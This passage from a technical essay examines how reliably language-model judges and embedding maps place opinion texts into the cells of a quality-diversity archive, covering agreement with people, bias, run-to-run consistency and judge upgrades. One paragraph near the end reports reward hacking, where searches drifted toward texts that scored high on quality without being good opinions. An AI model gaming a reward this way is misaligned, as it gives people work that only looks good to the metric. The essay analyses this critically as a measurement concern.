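*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, October 2026) compares a recent judge with people, though on other labels. It reports that the judge matched human labels 89.9% of the time and people matched each other 91.6%. Both figures average seven labels, four of which are quality checks, such as whether the story is complete. On the three labels that describe the kind of story, the judge matched people 85.4% of the time and people matched each other 84.8%. The judge's small lead means little, because it was compared with the combined human verdict, which smooths out individual quirks.

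Raw agreement also depends on how many labels there are. The judge matched people on 82.7% of labels for genre, which had nine options, and 81.7% for tone, which had three. If all labels were equally common, guessing would get 11% of genres and 33% of tones right, so the judge would have closed 81% of the gap between guessing and perfect agreement for genre but only 73% for tone. Chance agreement on a stance axis with three labels would be as high as for tone, or higher if one side dominates.

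### Why averages look better than single placements

Political scientists report much stronger results, mostly for averages. Le Mens and Gallego asked models to place a tweet or a sentence between 0 and 100 on a stated scale, or to return "NA" if the text had no relevant content. They placed a senator by averaging the scores of 100 tweets, and a manifesto by averaging the scores of its sentences. The best models' results correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks from experts, crowds of online workers and roll-call votes.

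Benoit and colleagues averaged up to 18 scores per manifesto and issue, from different combinations of models and prompts. The averages' correlations with the expert ratings were mostly between 0.87 and 0.92. That is about as high as they could go, since the average ratings from two random halves of the experts typically correlated at around 0.90.

An average can be this accurate even when the scores behind it are poor. Write the judge's score for text $k$ by author $i$ as

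$$s_{ik} = \theta_i + u_{ik} + b + e_{ik}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the author's usual position, $u_{ik}$ is how far this text departs from it, $b$ is an error that affects every text, and $e_{ik}$ is random error. Averaging the scores of $n$ texts divides the variance of $u$ and $e$ by $n$. If $\theta$ has a variance of 1 and $u$ and $e$ together have a variance of 4, a single score correlates with the author's position at 0.45, and an average over 100 texts correlates at 0.98.

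$u$ is noise when estimating a senator's position, but an archive has to place the text itself, at $\theta_i + u_{ik}$, so it needs to measure $u$ too. It also has only one text to score. Averaging several scores for that text would shrink $e$ but would not remove any misreading the scores share.

A correlation is also unaffected by $b$. If a judge placed every answer one step too far towards legalisation, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the correct scores, but almost every text would be in the wrong cell.

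Le Mens and Gallego also report results for single tweets. Across both parties, the correlations for three GPT-4 models are just as high, at 0.90 to 0.94, but within one party they drop to between 0.66 and 0.72. Most of the overall correlation evidently comes from telling Democrats from Republicans. The human ratings are also noisier within a party, but that can't explain the whole drop. A perfect judge could still correlate with them up to the square root of their reliability, which is 0.89 for Democrats and 0.93 for Republicans.

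These models also left some tweets unscored. GPT-4 Turbo, which had the highest correlation, scored only 469 of the 899 tweets and returned "NA" for the rest. The tweets it skipped had fewer human ratings, so many of the raters had also found them unpolitical. Skipping them was sensible, but the 0.94 correlation therefore covers mainly tweets with a clear political message. An archive that left out its difficult texts would lose some unusual opinions.

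Even if a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.92 with true positions, an archive could put about a third of texts in the wrong cell. Suppose texts are spread evenly over five cells with true positions 0 to 4, and the judge's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6. The correlation is then 0.92, and rounding each score to the nearest cell puts about 68% of the texts in the right place. Nearly all the others are one cell away, so the archive would rarely confuse firm opponents with firm supporters, but it would often confuse "only people who are already dying" with "anyone with a serious incurable illness".

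Le Mens and Gallego estimate that the best models' score for a tweet is about as accurate as the average of four or more human raters. But a correlation from a study of senators or parties shouldn't be quoted as the accuracy of a cell.

Averaging scores over the sentences of one text, as Le Mens and Gallego did for manifestos, isn't a good solution either, because points for and against can cancel out to a middle score, as they can with averaged embeddings. Benoit and colleagues instead had a model summarise what each manifesto proposed on an issue, in 300 to 400 words, and scored the summary. Scoring the full text gave substantially worse results, which is another reason to extract the position from a long answer before scoring it.

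### Errors that more scores won't remove

A judge's political leaning may affect its labels. On answers about Russia and Ukraine, Chalkidis found that the labels from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, differed more from those of the American and European judges than those two judges' labels differed from each other. For GPT 5.4 mini's answers, DeepSeek's scores were on average only 0.04 points closer to the pro-Russian end than the majority labels, on a scale that spans four points. The gap reached 0.20 for texts that pro-Russian users requested in the more natural prompts. DeepSeek's own votes count toward the majority labels, so these figures somewhat understate its difference from the other judges.

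Using several judges helps only if their leanings differ. Röttger and colleagues found that eight models took very similar stances when writing about political issues. On a divergence measure that runs from 0 (identical distributions of stances) to 1, even the least similar pair of models averaged 0.02. On the 20 issues with voter data, the models' stances were also much closer to those of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. Models that lean one way when writing may not lean that way when judging, but if they do, a majority vote among these models would preserve the lean.

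One can test for a lean with mirrored pairs. People write an answer $t$ for legalisation and an equally firm answer $t'$ against it, and the judge scores both on a scale from −2 to 2. The lean over $N$ pairs is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s(t_i) + s(t'_i)}{2}.$$

If the supporters average 1.8 and the opponents −1.2, the lean is 0.3 towards legalisation. The writers and labellers should come from both sides, since otherwise the test may measure their politics instead of the judge's.

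Tone is a separate source of error. Besides the study of Congress, Burnham scored 10,000 Twitter users on two scales, one for policy views and one for feelings about politicians and political groups. The users were less polarised on policy than on feelings. They also posted far more about feelings, averaging 499 tweets about Donald Trump and 16 about guns. A judge asked whether such a text is liberal or conservative could easily report whom the author dislikes instead. Asking about a specific law makes this less likely. One check is to rewrite answers in an angrier or warmer tone without changing the law they support, then count how many the judge moves to a different cell. This is a more natural version of the word-swapping test that Allaway and McKeown ran on stance classifiers.

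The judge may also rely on what it knows or assumes about the author. Benoit and colleagues tested this by deleting party names from the summaries and having GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones. This is good evidence that the names didn't influence the scoring step, but outside knowledge could still have influenced the summaries, because the models wrote them from manifestos that contained the names.

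Models do seem to fill gaps in this way. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a policy from the document's general ideology, whereas Claude and Gemini more often only reported the issue as missing. A judge might likewise score an answer full of religious language as opposing the legalisation of assisted dying, even if the answer never says what the law should be.

Using recent texts partly guards against memorisation. Le Mens and Gallego chose tweets from after GPT-4's training cut-off, which the model can't have memorised, and it still reached 0.90. A model-written answer has no famous author to recognise, but it may give the judge a clue by opening with "As a priest" or "As a palliative care nurse". The best check is to swap such openings between otherwise identical answers and see whether the scores change, because deleting them shows only that the judge can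 score the answers without the clue.

Some texts imply a side without stating it. Chalkidis had a language model write user prompts that conveyed a side through presuppositions, selected facts or partisan sources, not just loaded words. Two people and two language models then labelled the side. On requests for information, the people's labels matched the intended ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the models' labels scored 0.69. On requests for an opinion or for help with writing, people and models all scored 0.97 or higher. There were only 50 prompts in total, so the gap comes from a few texts. Still, it appears where one would expect it, in questions that seem neutral unless the reader notices their presuppositions.

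An answer could imply opposition to assisted dying by listing cases in which safeguards failed and proposing nothing. Most readers would recognize the opposition, but a judge that must quote the words behind its score would find none. A sarcastic answer might praise assisted dying for saving hospitals money, so that its literal words express support even though its author is opposed. A checking set should include both kinds of answer, each paired with a plain statement of the same view. People should label the answers before seeing the judge's scores, because they may also disagree about which stance an answer takes.

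### Whether named stances match people's own groupings

A judge can pass all these tests and still sort texts into groups that mean little to the people who hold the opinions. Chalkidis objects that IssueBench includes prompts about "climate change being good", a position that hardly anyone holds. If an axis had that position at one end, the cell there would be either empty or full of artificial texts.

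Chalkidis instead contrasts climate urgency with climate moderation. These are recognisable camps, but each combines several claims. Moderation includes doubts about how severe warming will be, concern about energy prices and a preference for adaptation. Someone who expects severe warming but opposes binding targets fits neither end and would probably score in the middle, like someone with no opinion. Chalkidis acknowledges that a single scale can't represent a person who takes parts of both positions.

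Asking readers which answers they agree with can reveal such mismatches. Suppose 100 people read A3, which says that people have no right to decide how their lives end, and A4, which warns of pressure on vulnerable people. If 45 agree with A4 and 25 of those also agree with A3, then 20 of A4's 45 supporters reject A3, even though the two answers share a cell. The stance label is accurate, but these readers wouldn't accept A3 as a substitute for A4.

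The same kind of data can show which views an archive lacks. Researchers call a set of answers Overton-pluralistic if it covers the views that people hold or find reasonable. To measure this, one can ask each of $M$ people whether at least one text in the archive $A$ expresses their view well:

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{some text in } A \text{ expresses person } j\text{'s view}\bigr].$$

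Unlike coverage, $V$ doesn't depend on how the axes are divided. An archive could fill every cell and still have a $V$ of 70%. The next step would be to ask the other 30% what is missing. They might hold a view that needs a new label, such as opposition on the grounds that palliative care should come first, or their view might already have a cell, but with a text that expresses it badly.

The overall share can hide a neglected minority. If 90% of 900 supporters find their view in the archive but only 30% of 100 opponents do, $V$ is 84%. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers it to 60%. But someone has to decide which groups to count, and sorting people only into supporters and opponents would reuse the stance axis that the test was meant to check. It's safer to group people by the texts they agree with, which can separate opponents who fear pressure on disabled people from opponents who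 object on religious grounds.

Collecting these ratings for every new text would be slow, so a project will probably want a fixed reference set of human viewpoints. One example is the set of essays that Kim and colleagues collected from New York Times debates, but people who write for a newspaper debate aren't a representative sample of the public. A view missing from such a set may be rare, or the people who hold it may not have been asked to write.

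## Checking that placements repeat across runs and models

The tests in the last two sections compare a placement with a reference once. A search makes hundreds of placements, and someone may add to the archive months later with a newer model. That raises three separate questions:

- Does the same text get the same place twice when nothing has changed?
- Does it keep that place when someone changes the prompt or the model?
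- Can someone compare two archives cell by cell?

A fixed embedding model returns almost exactly the same vector each time it processes a text, so nearly all the variation in its placements comes from changes to the setup. A language model judge can give the same text different scores across runs even when the setup stays the same.

### What moves a learned axis

If the embedding model and the map that reduces its vectors stay fixed, repeated placements differ only by rounding errors, which matter only for texts on the very edge of a cell. UMAP also uses random numbers when it places new texts, so its seed has to stay fixed too.

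Retraining the autoencoder changes placements much more, so AURORA recomputes every descriptor afterwards. Grillotti and Cully expect a standard autoencoder to arrange the space differently even between two runs of the same experiment. For example, answers near (1.3, −0.4) could be religious objections in one run and personal stories in the next.

Principal components need no random seed, but they have two weaknesses of their own. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so refitting can flip an axis and swap its two ends. Components with similar variances can also rotate when the sample of texts changes slightly. If two traits have variances $a$ and $b$ in the sample, with $a > b$, and a covariance $c$ between them, the components turn away from the traits by an angle $\theta$, where

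$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{a - b}.$$

Suppose tone has a variance of 3, length has a variance of 2.9, and the two are unrelated. In a sample of 200 texts, a chance covariance of 0.2 is ordinary, and it turns the axes by 38 degrees, so each axis mixes tone and length. With variances of 5 and 1, the same covariance would turn the axes by only 3 degrees.

To undo a flip or rotation, one can run the same test texts through the old and new maps, put their centred coordinates in the rows of $X$ and $Y$ respectively, and find the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises $\lVert X - YR \rVert^2$. Any difference left after applying $R$ to the new coordinates means that texts have moved relative to each other. If that movement is large, the archive needs rebuilding.

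A new embedding model produces different vectors, often with a different number of dimensions. The old map doesn't work on them, so someone has to embed every text again and fit a new map.

Freezing the encoder avoids all this and makes runs comparable. But a frozen map gives coordinates to every text, including texts unlike anything it was fitted on. If no reference text proposed letting a court decide each case, an answer that does will be placed near texts with similar wording. One can detect this problem by measuring how far each reference text is from its nearest neighbour among the others in the full embedding space, and noting the distance that only 1% of them exceed. If 10% of new answers are further than that from every reference text, the map is probably out of date. Freezing also requires lasting access to the embedding model. Since a provider can withdraw a hosted model, one with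 downloadable weights is safer.

### Stable rankings don't mean stable cells

A recent experiment on opinion diversity tested what happens when the embedding model changes. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 open-ended questions from real users to seven chat models. The conditions varied how much the prompt said about an imagined speaker and whether the model answered once, over several turns or in a group discussion. A language model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and an embedding model turned each opinion into a vector $x_i$. The main measure was the mean distance over all pairs of the $N$ opinions:

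$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(x_i, x_j)\bigr).$$

For two of the chat models, Yao repeated the measurement with two other embedding models. The ranking of the conditions changed little, with rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.96, but question by question the correlations were only 0.67 to 0.78. Conditions swapped places only if their mean distances differed by less than 0.02, but some of the interesting differences are that small. In Gemini's answers, for example, adding age, race and other details to a one-sentence occupation lowered the mean distance by 0.019.

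Changing the model that extracts the opinions had a similar effect. The ranking of conditions stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.986. But on average, only 57% of the distinct opinions that either extractor found in an answer were found by both.

A stable ranking of conditions therefore doesn't show that individual texts would stay in their cells. The mean distance doesn't depend on which opinion has which vector. If a new embedding model swapped the vectors of A1 and A4, the archive would have a supporter in the opponents' cell and an opponent in the supporters' cell, but the mean distance would not change.

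Yao also counted groups of similar opinions, which is closer to counting cells. For DeepSeek's answers, a loose similarity threshold of 0.55 gave 61 groups per question without a persona and 72 with an occupation. A strict threshold of 0.75 reversed the order, giving 183 and 134. The answers without a persona contained about twice as many opinions, and a strict threshold puts nearly every opinion in its own group. Anyone comparing archives by the number of groups should fix the threshold beforehand and compare equal numbers of opinions.

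A human check gave only weak support to the embedding measure. Annotators read 42 pairs of answers without knowing the conditions and said which answer in each pair contained the broader range of viewpoints. In 84 judgments, they chose the occupation-only answer 38% of the time and the answer with added demographic details 29% of the time, and otherwise mostly saw no difference. This fits the finding that more detail doesn't reliably add diversity, but the difference between the two percentages was not statistically significant, and two people rating the same pair agreed only 52% of the time.

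In another comparison, annotators tended to find answers written with only an occupation broader than answers written with a full life story, while the embedding measure slightly favoured the life-story answers for most models. Yao suggests the annotators may have been following their instructions not to count biographical detail. The check also compared single answers instead of whole sets, and Yao does not present it as a validation of the measure.

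### How often a judge repeats itself

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate, which is the share of calls that differ from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6% but varied widely across questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of the questions had flip rates above 20%.

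For a question with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 20%, two calls will disagree 32% of the time, since $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. At temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to how the provider's servers process requests. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied between calls, so a clear stance label should flip less often.

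Larger studies also find that consistency depends heavily on the judge and the task. The most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers work closer to stance labelling. Seven open models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 annotation studies ten times at temperature 1. LLaMA 3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B changed their labels most often, while Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models were much more consistent. For some models, the labels changed on the same texts that human annotators disagreed about. Repeated calls may therefore help find answers that need a human reader or a clearer rule.

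A judge can also give the same label for different reasons. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), several language model deployments answered 70 prompts five times each. Even when the label was the same in all five runs, the passages cited as evidence differed on up to 30 prompts, depending on the deployment. Similarly, if an answer opposes assisted dying on two grounds, a judge could assign it the same stance in every run but a different main ground, so both stance and main ground need testing.

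Repeatable placements can still be inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0. Two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but favoured answers in a particular position. Qwen 3 8B chose that position 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias. A stance judge picks from a list of labels, so the equivalent check is to reverse the list and count how many texts receive a different label.

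### When the prompt or the judge changes

When Yagubyan also reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) tested rewording on a model that labelled 1,000 job tasks by how exposed they were to automation. The yes-or-no labels from three rewordings matched the originals for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. On the full scale, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level. A one-step shift makes little difference to an average, but in an archive it moves an answer to a different cell.

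The three rewordings agreed with each other more closely than with the original. One model wrote all three, so they may share an interpretation that the original doesn't have. Test prompts written by different people or models would be better.

Adding worked examples to a judge's prompt can make its labels worse. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the judge's genre labels matched people's for 80% of stories when the prompt contained no examples. Agreement was 50% with two examples, 66.7% with four and 56.7% with eight. Most of the disagreements were over stories that the judge had labeled as romances.

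These figures don't show how changing the prompt would change the placement of the same stories, because each prompt guided a separate search and people labelled the stories from that search. The samples seem small, since every percentage fits a count out of 30. A fall from 80% to 50% is hard to explain by chance, but the differences between two, four and eight examples could easily be noise. Readers rated the stories from searches with four and eight examples higher for quality than those from searches with none, so someone who checked only quality would have kept the examples and missed the drop in agreement.

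Replacing the judge is even riskier. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested two kinds of upgrade on four datasets. Moving from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 4-billion-parameter one clearly improved accuracy on two of the datasets. Successive releases of MiniMax's models differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, with no reliable improvement.

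Two equally accurate judges can still assign different labels. If each is right about 90% of texts but they make their mistakes on different ones, they can disagree on as many as 20%. Upgrading a judge could therefore change the placement of up to a fifth of the texts in an archive, even if its benchmark accuracy stays the same. Yagubyan's two judges had almost the same average flip rate, but their majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 questions.

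General rankings of judges are little help in choosing a replacement. Neither MT-Bench nor JudgeBench tests stance, and a judge's rank can differ widely between them. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth out of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness.

### How an archive collects errors

An archive is more sensitive to rare errors than an average is, because one misplaced text is enough to fill a cell. Suppose none of 200 answers supports legal help for people with a serious incurable illness who aren't dying, so the cell for score 2 should stay empty. If each answer has a 2% chance of landing there by mistake, the probability that the cell is falsely filled is

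$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98.$$

On average, four answers will land there, and the archive will keep the best of them. Coverage will rise, and no one will be able to detect the mistake from the numbers.

One remedy is to ask for three judgments and accept the placement only if at least two give that cell. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false placement falls to $3(0.02)^2(0.98) + (0.02)^3 \approx 0.0012$ per answer. The chance that at least one of 200 answers falsely fills the cell is then about 21%.

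But three calls to the same judge aren't independent. A judge that misses the sarcasm in an answer will probably miss it again. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation $\rho$ between the errors in repeated votes, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that the votes are always wrong together. On one dataset, $\rho$ was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges.

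They model this by giving each text its own error probability $q$, drawn from a beta distribution whose average is $p$. With $s = 1/\rho - 1$, the probability that at least two of three votes are wrong is

$$3E[q^2] - 2E[q^3], \quad E[q^2] = p^2 + \rho p(1-p), \quad E[q^3] = E[q^2]\,\frac{ps + 2}{s + 2}.$$

On the same dataset, predictions of a panel's accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points. Predictions from this model were off by 0.8. Applied to the 200 answers with $p = 0.02$, the model gives these probabilities of a falsely filled cell:

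| Correlation between errors | Two of three votes needed | All three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 98% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.7, the two-of-three rule has almost no benefit. The measured correlations come from choices between pairs of answers, so a stance judge's may be lower, but even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit. Requiring all three votes helps more but rejects more genuine answers. If each vote has an independent 90% chance of being correct on a genuine answer, the two-of-three rule accepts that answer 97% of the time, and the unanimous rule only 73%.

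Adding votes from the same judge won't fix errors that those votes share. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 votes matched the majority of 50 with 95% probability on average, but all 50 votes came from the same judge and could repeat the same misreading. Using different models should make the errors less correlated, and the QDAIF paper suggests an ensemble of judges for this reason. However, Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels given the same prompt also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

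A human reader is the better safeguard here. An archive with 35 cells holds at most 35 texts, so one person can read all of it in an afternoon. If the reader removes a misplaced text, the search may put another misplaced text in the same cell, so someone needs to read the final archive too.

### Remedies from search under noise

Robotics researchers have the same problem when sensors are noisy or a robot starts in a slightly different posture. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, treat a solution's quality and descriptor as distributions instead of fixed values. They explain that ordinary MAP-Elites tends to fill its archive with lucky solutions, because a solution that gets an unusual descriptor once can be placed in a rare cell and the algorithm never evaluates it again.

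The simplest remedy is to evaluate every new solution several times, but most of those evaluations go to solutions that never enter the archive. Adaptive sampling keeps evaluating a new solution only while it looks promising, and the solution can replace a cell's current occupant only after it has been evaluated as many times as the occupant. Each time a new solution challenges the occupant, the search also evaluates the occupant again. If later evaluations place the occupant in another cell, it moves there, and if it lands outside its main cell too often, the search discards it. Each cell keeps some reserve solutions to replace an occupant that leaves.

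Another method, archive sampling, re-evaluates every solution in the archive at each generation, then empties the archive and puts the solutions back according to the new results. This would be practical for texts, since re-scoring up to 35 stored answers after every 100 new ones would add at most 175 judgments to a search with 500 evaluations. Guo and colleagues also re-evaluate their stored texts periodically.

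Deep-Grid, by contrast, avoids repeated evaluations. It stores several solutions per cell and lets new ones replace any of them, so a cell gradually fills with solutions whose variants also land there. The method assumes that similar solutions have similar descriptors, which is doubtful for opinions, since adding "not" to A1 would reverse its stance. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) proposes Extract-ME as a reliable first choice for anyone who has a new noisy task and doesn't want to compare all these methods.

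The robotics methods average the descriptors or take the median. For stance labels, the most common label is a better rule, because averaging would put a text scored 0, 3 and 3 in cell 2, a label it never received. A person should read any text that gets three different labels before it is placed.

After a noisy search, the archive may look better than it is. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (2023) contrasts this "illusory" archive with a "corrected" one, built after evaluating each stored solution many more times. Flageat and Cully use the median of 512 evaluations per solution. Perhaps five judgments are enough for a text, but they have to be new, because the old ones helped to select the texts. Suppose an archive fills 28 of 35 cells, and new judgments move four of its texts into cells that already hold better ones. Coverage then falls from 80% to 24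 of 35, or 69%.

*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) also scores how reproducible each solution's descriptor is. For a text, this score could be the share of new judgments that place it in its assigned cell. Printing "5 of 5" or "3 of 5" beside each answer would show readers which placements to trust.

### A routine for version changes

A fixed test set can show whether a change is harmless:

1. Collect about 200 answers with labels that people have agreed on. Include several for every cell, especially the rare ones, and some borderline cases.
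2. Save everything that affects placement. For a judge, this means the exact model version, the prompt, any examples and the temperature. For an embedding, it means the model, the fitted map and the random seed.
3. Score the test set twice without changing anything. The share of answers that move is the baseline.
4. After every change, score the set again and compare the placements with the old ones.
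5. If the share that moves exceeds the baseline by more than five percentage points, treat the archive as out of date.

The five-point threshold suits a test set of 200 answers. If 4% of answers move when nothing has changed and 11% move after an upgrade, the seven-point difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it probably isn't due to chance. Moves in a single direction need a stricter limit. If six answers all move from score 1 to score 2, that is only 3% of the set, but it suggests that the new judge places the boundary between those scores differently. Even if no answers move, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

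If the new judge matches the agreed labels better than the old version does, it makes sense to adopt it and rebuild the archive. If it matches them worse, the old version should stay in use for as long as it remains available. A new embedding model always requires a rebuild, and the triplet test can show whether the rebuild is worthwhile.

Rebuilding should start from every answer the search has produced, including the ones it discarded. The new judge may put an answer in an empty cell even though the old judge rejected it as a weaker duplicate. Storing a few thousand short texts takes almost no disk space.

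### Comparing two archives

A cell-by-cell comparison only makes sense if the same judge version, or the same frozen map, has placed the texts in both archives. Two AURORA runs can't be compared this way because each has its own axes. Pooling the texts from both archives, shuffling them and placing them all again with one system solves this problem.

Some differences will still be due to chance. Yao split the opinions from a single condition into random halves, and about 29% of the opinion groups in one half had no match in the other, even though the model, prompt and embedding were the same for both. If two archives differ in a similar share of their cells, that alone is weak evidence that one search method finds views the other misses.

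Running each method several times gives a fairer comparison. Suppose one method fills a cell in all five of its runs and another fills it in none. If both methods had a 50% chance of filling that cell in each run, a split like this would happen about 0.2% of the time. Among 35 such cells, however, the chance of seeing it in at least one is about 7%, so a surprising difference in a single cell is worth confirming with new runs.

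## Comparing the two when they steer a search

Pooling the two archives and placing every text with one system, as the previous section suggested, requires choosing a system. The embedding map and the judge would each favour the search it steered, because that search spent its whole budget filling that system's cells. A fair comparison needs a third grid that steered neither search. For contested questions, the obvious choice is a set of human labels.

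### A third grid

In an invented example, two searches each generate 500 answers about assisted dying. One uses a learned map with 20 cells. The other uses a judge that gives each answer one of five stance labels and one of four grounds, which also makes 20 cells. People who don't know which search an answer came from then give every stored answer one of the same five stance labels.

| Archive (invented numbers) | Embedding cells filled, of 20 | Judge cells filled, of 20 | Human-labelled stances, of 5 |
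|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Judge search | 9 | 15 | 4 |

Each search scores higher than the other on its own grid. Human labellers found only two of the five stances in the first archive, although it covered 90% of its own map. This could happen if all 18 texts supported legalisation, either for dying patients or for every adult, and differed mainly in whether they were personal stories, legal arguments or letters to an editor. In the second archive, the judge reported all five stances but the labellers found only four, because they thought the texts the judge had scored 2 belonged at 1.

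The third grid isn't neutral, because someone has to choose what people label. Labeling only stance favors a judge that scores stance. If people also label the main reason each essay gives, an archive with one good essay per stance no longer gets a full score, and an embedding search gets credit for any unusual arguments it finds.

The two searches should differ only in their axis, with the same starting texts, the same model writing new texts, the same number of new texts and the same method of scoring quality. People should also rate the quality of the results afterwards, because a search may find texts that score well without being good.

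### Opinions on plant-based food

The most direct comparison on text is in an appendix to *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF). The researchers replaced QDAIF's judge with a 13-billion-parameter embedding model for both the axis and the quality score, then ran the same kind of search for opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based foods.

The embedding axis came from two opposed statements, one of them "This is a positive opinion". For each new text, the search measured its cosine distances to the positive statement, $d_+$, and the negative one, $d_-$, and combined them into one number between 0 and 1. One simple way to do this is $d_-/(d_+ + d_-)$, which gives 0.625 when $d_+$ is 0.3 and $d_-$ is 0.5. The search scored quality as the text's cosine similarity to a description of the topic, counting negative values as 0.

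The researchers compared the two kinds of feedback in four setups. The search started either from three hand-written opinions or from texts that the model wrote without examples. The model then wrote each new text after seeing a few existing ones as examples. One version of the search (LMX) replaced all these examples at each step, and the other (LMX-Replace) replaced only one.

Two annotators then read five texts from each archive without knowing which method had produced them. They rated quality from 1 to 5 and labelled each opinion positive, negative or neither. The human QD score adds up the average quality of the texts under each label. It appears to be scaled to a maximum score of 1, which requires the highest quality rating under all three labels.

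| Setup | Human QD score: embeddings | Human QD score: judge | Quality: embeddings | Quality: judge | Label agreement: embeddings | Label agreement: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMX, no examples | 0.242 | 0.350 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 50% | 80% |
| LMX, hand-written examples | 0.308 | 0.617 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 60% | 100% |
| LMX-Replace, no examples | 0.417 | 0.833 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 80% | 60% |
| LMX-Replace, hand-written examples | 0.500 | 0.739 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 80% | 70% |

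The judge won all four pairs, with an average human QD score of 0.63 against 0.37. But this result is weak evidence about the axes, because the judge's advantage was probably almost entirely in quality. Each set's human QD score was within 0.04 of its average quality rating divided by 5. If a set had lacked one of the three labels, its score should have been roughly a third lower than that. So the annotators probably found all three kinds of opinion in nearly every set, whichever method had produced it.

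The label agreement columns are more informative about the axes, but they are inconclusive. They show how often an annotator's label matched the text's place on the search's own axis. With five texts and two annotators, each percentage is based on ten comparisons. In total, the judge matched 31 of 40 human labels and the embeddings 27. But the embeddings did better in both LMX-Replace pairs, with a combined 16 matches out of 20 to the judge's 13.

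Reward hacking probably explains much of the difference in quality. In the embedding searches, the texts with the highest quality scores ended up very similar to the description of the topic, which easily raises cosine similarity but makes for a poor opinion. The judge had a milder form of the same problem. Its quality scores generally rose with the human ratings, but the relationship disappeared among texts scoring from 0.995 to 1. Searches with the judge also did much worse when they started without examples, with an average human QD score of 0.383 across opinions and two kinds of story, compared with 0.772 when they started from hand-written texts. The researchers suspect that the searches without examples drifted towards odd texts that the judge scored highly.

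The whole human study collected 280 ratings on 28 sets of texts, including the stories. To compare labels, the researchers grouped the 20 bins of each axis into three, counting only the two middle bins as neutral. Placements on the axis matched a given annotator's label 73% of the time, as often as the two annotators matched each other. Agreement with the axis rose to 82% where both annotators gave the same label, and to 95% where that label was not neutral. These last two figures leave out the hardest texts, which an archive of positions can't do because conditional answers are among those it most needs to place correctly.

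The experiment also covered only one mild topic, used models from 2023, and relied on co-authors and colleagues as annotators. A more serious limit is that the axis and the quality score changed together. Running four searches, one for each combination of axis and quality score, would separate their effects. Both axes were named in advance, so the experiment didn't test a learned map like AURORA's.

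### Axes learned from comparisons

Ding and colleagues did test learned axes against AURORA, though not on text. Their method, Quality Diversity through Human Feedback, fits a linear projection to three-way comparisons, so that each item's features become a few coordinates. If someone has judged the first item to be more like the second than the third, and $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are their coordinates, training tries to reduce the triplet loss

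$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and the current projection puts A1 at a distance of 3 from A2 and 1 from A3. If someone says that A2 is more like A1, the loss is $0.5 + 3 - 1 = 2.5$, and training changes the projection to bring A2 closer and push A3 away. Once A3 is at least 0.5 further from A1 than A2 is, the loss is 0. The triplet test for embeddings checks the same inequality without the margin, so this method trains an axis on more or less the property that the test measures.

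The method collects comparisons in four rounds, at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search. The first solutions are mostly poor, and axes that suit them may not suit the better ones found later.

One experiment used a robot arm with ten joints, and the true axes were the position of the arm's tip. Another used a robot in a maze, and the true axes were the robot's final position. Ding and colleagues placed the solutions from every method on one grid of true positions, once with only the solutions left in the final archive and once with everything found during the search.

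| Axes that steered the search | Arm: final archive | Arm: everything found | Maze: final archive | Maze: everything found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (range over four versions) | 18.9–20.3% | 54.1–63.2% | 21.0–23.7% | 37.8–46.7% |
| Learned from comparisons, before the search only | 34.1% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 37.9% |
| Learned from comparisons, in four rounds | 59.9% | 77.3% | 27.2% | 51.3% |
| True axes | 79.5% | 79.5% | 52.6% | 52.7% |

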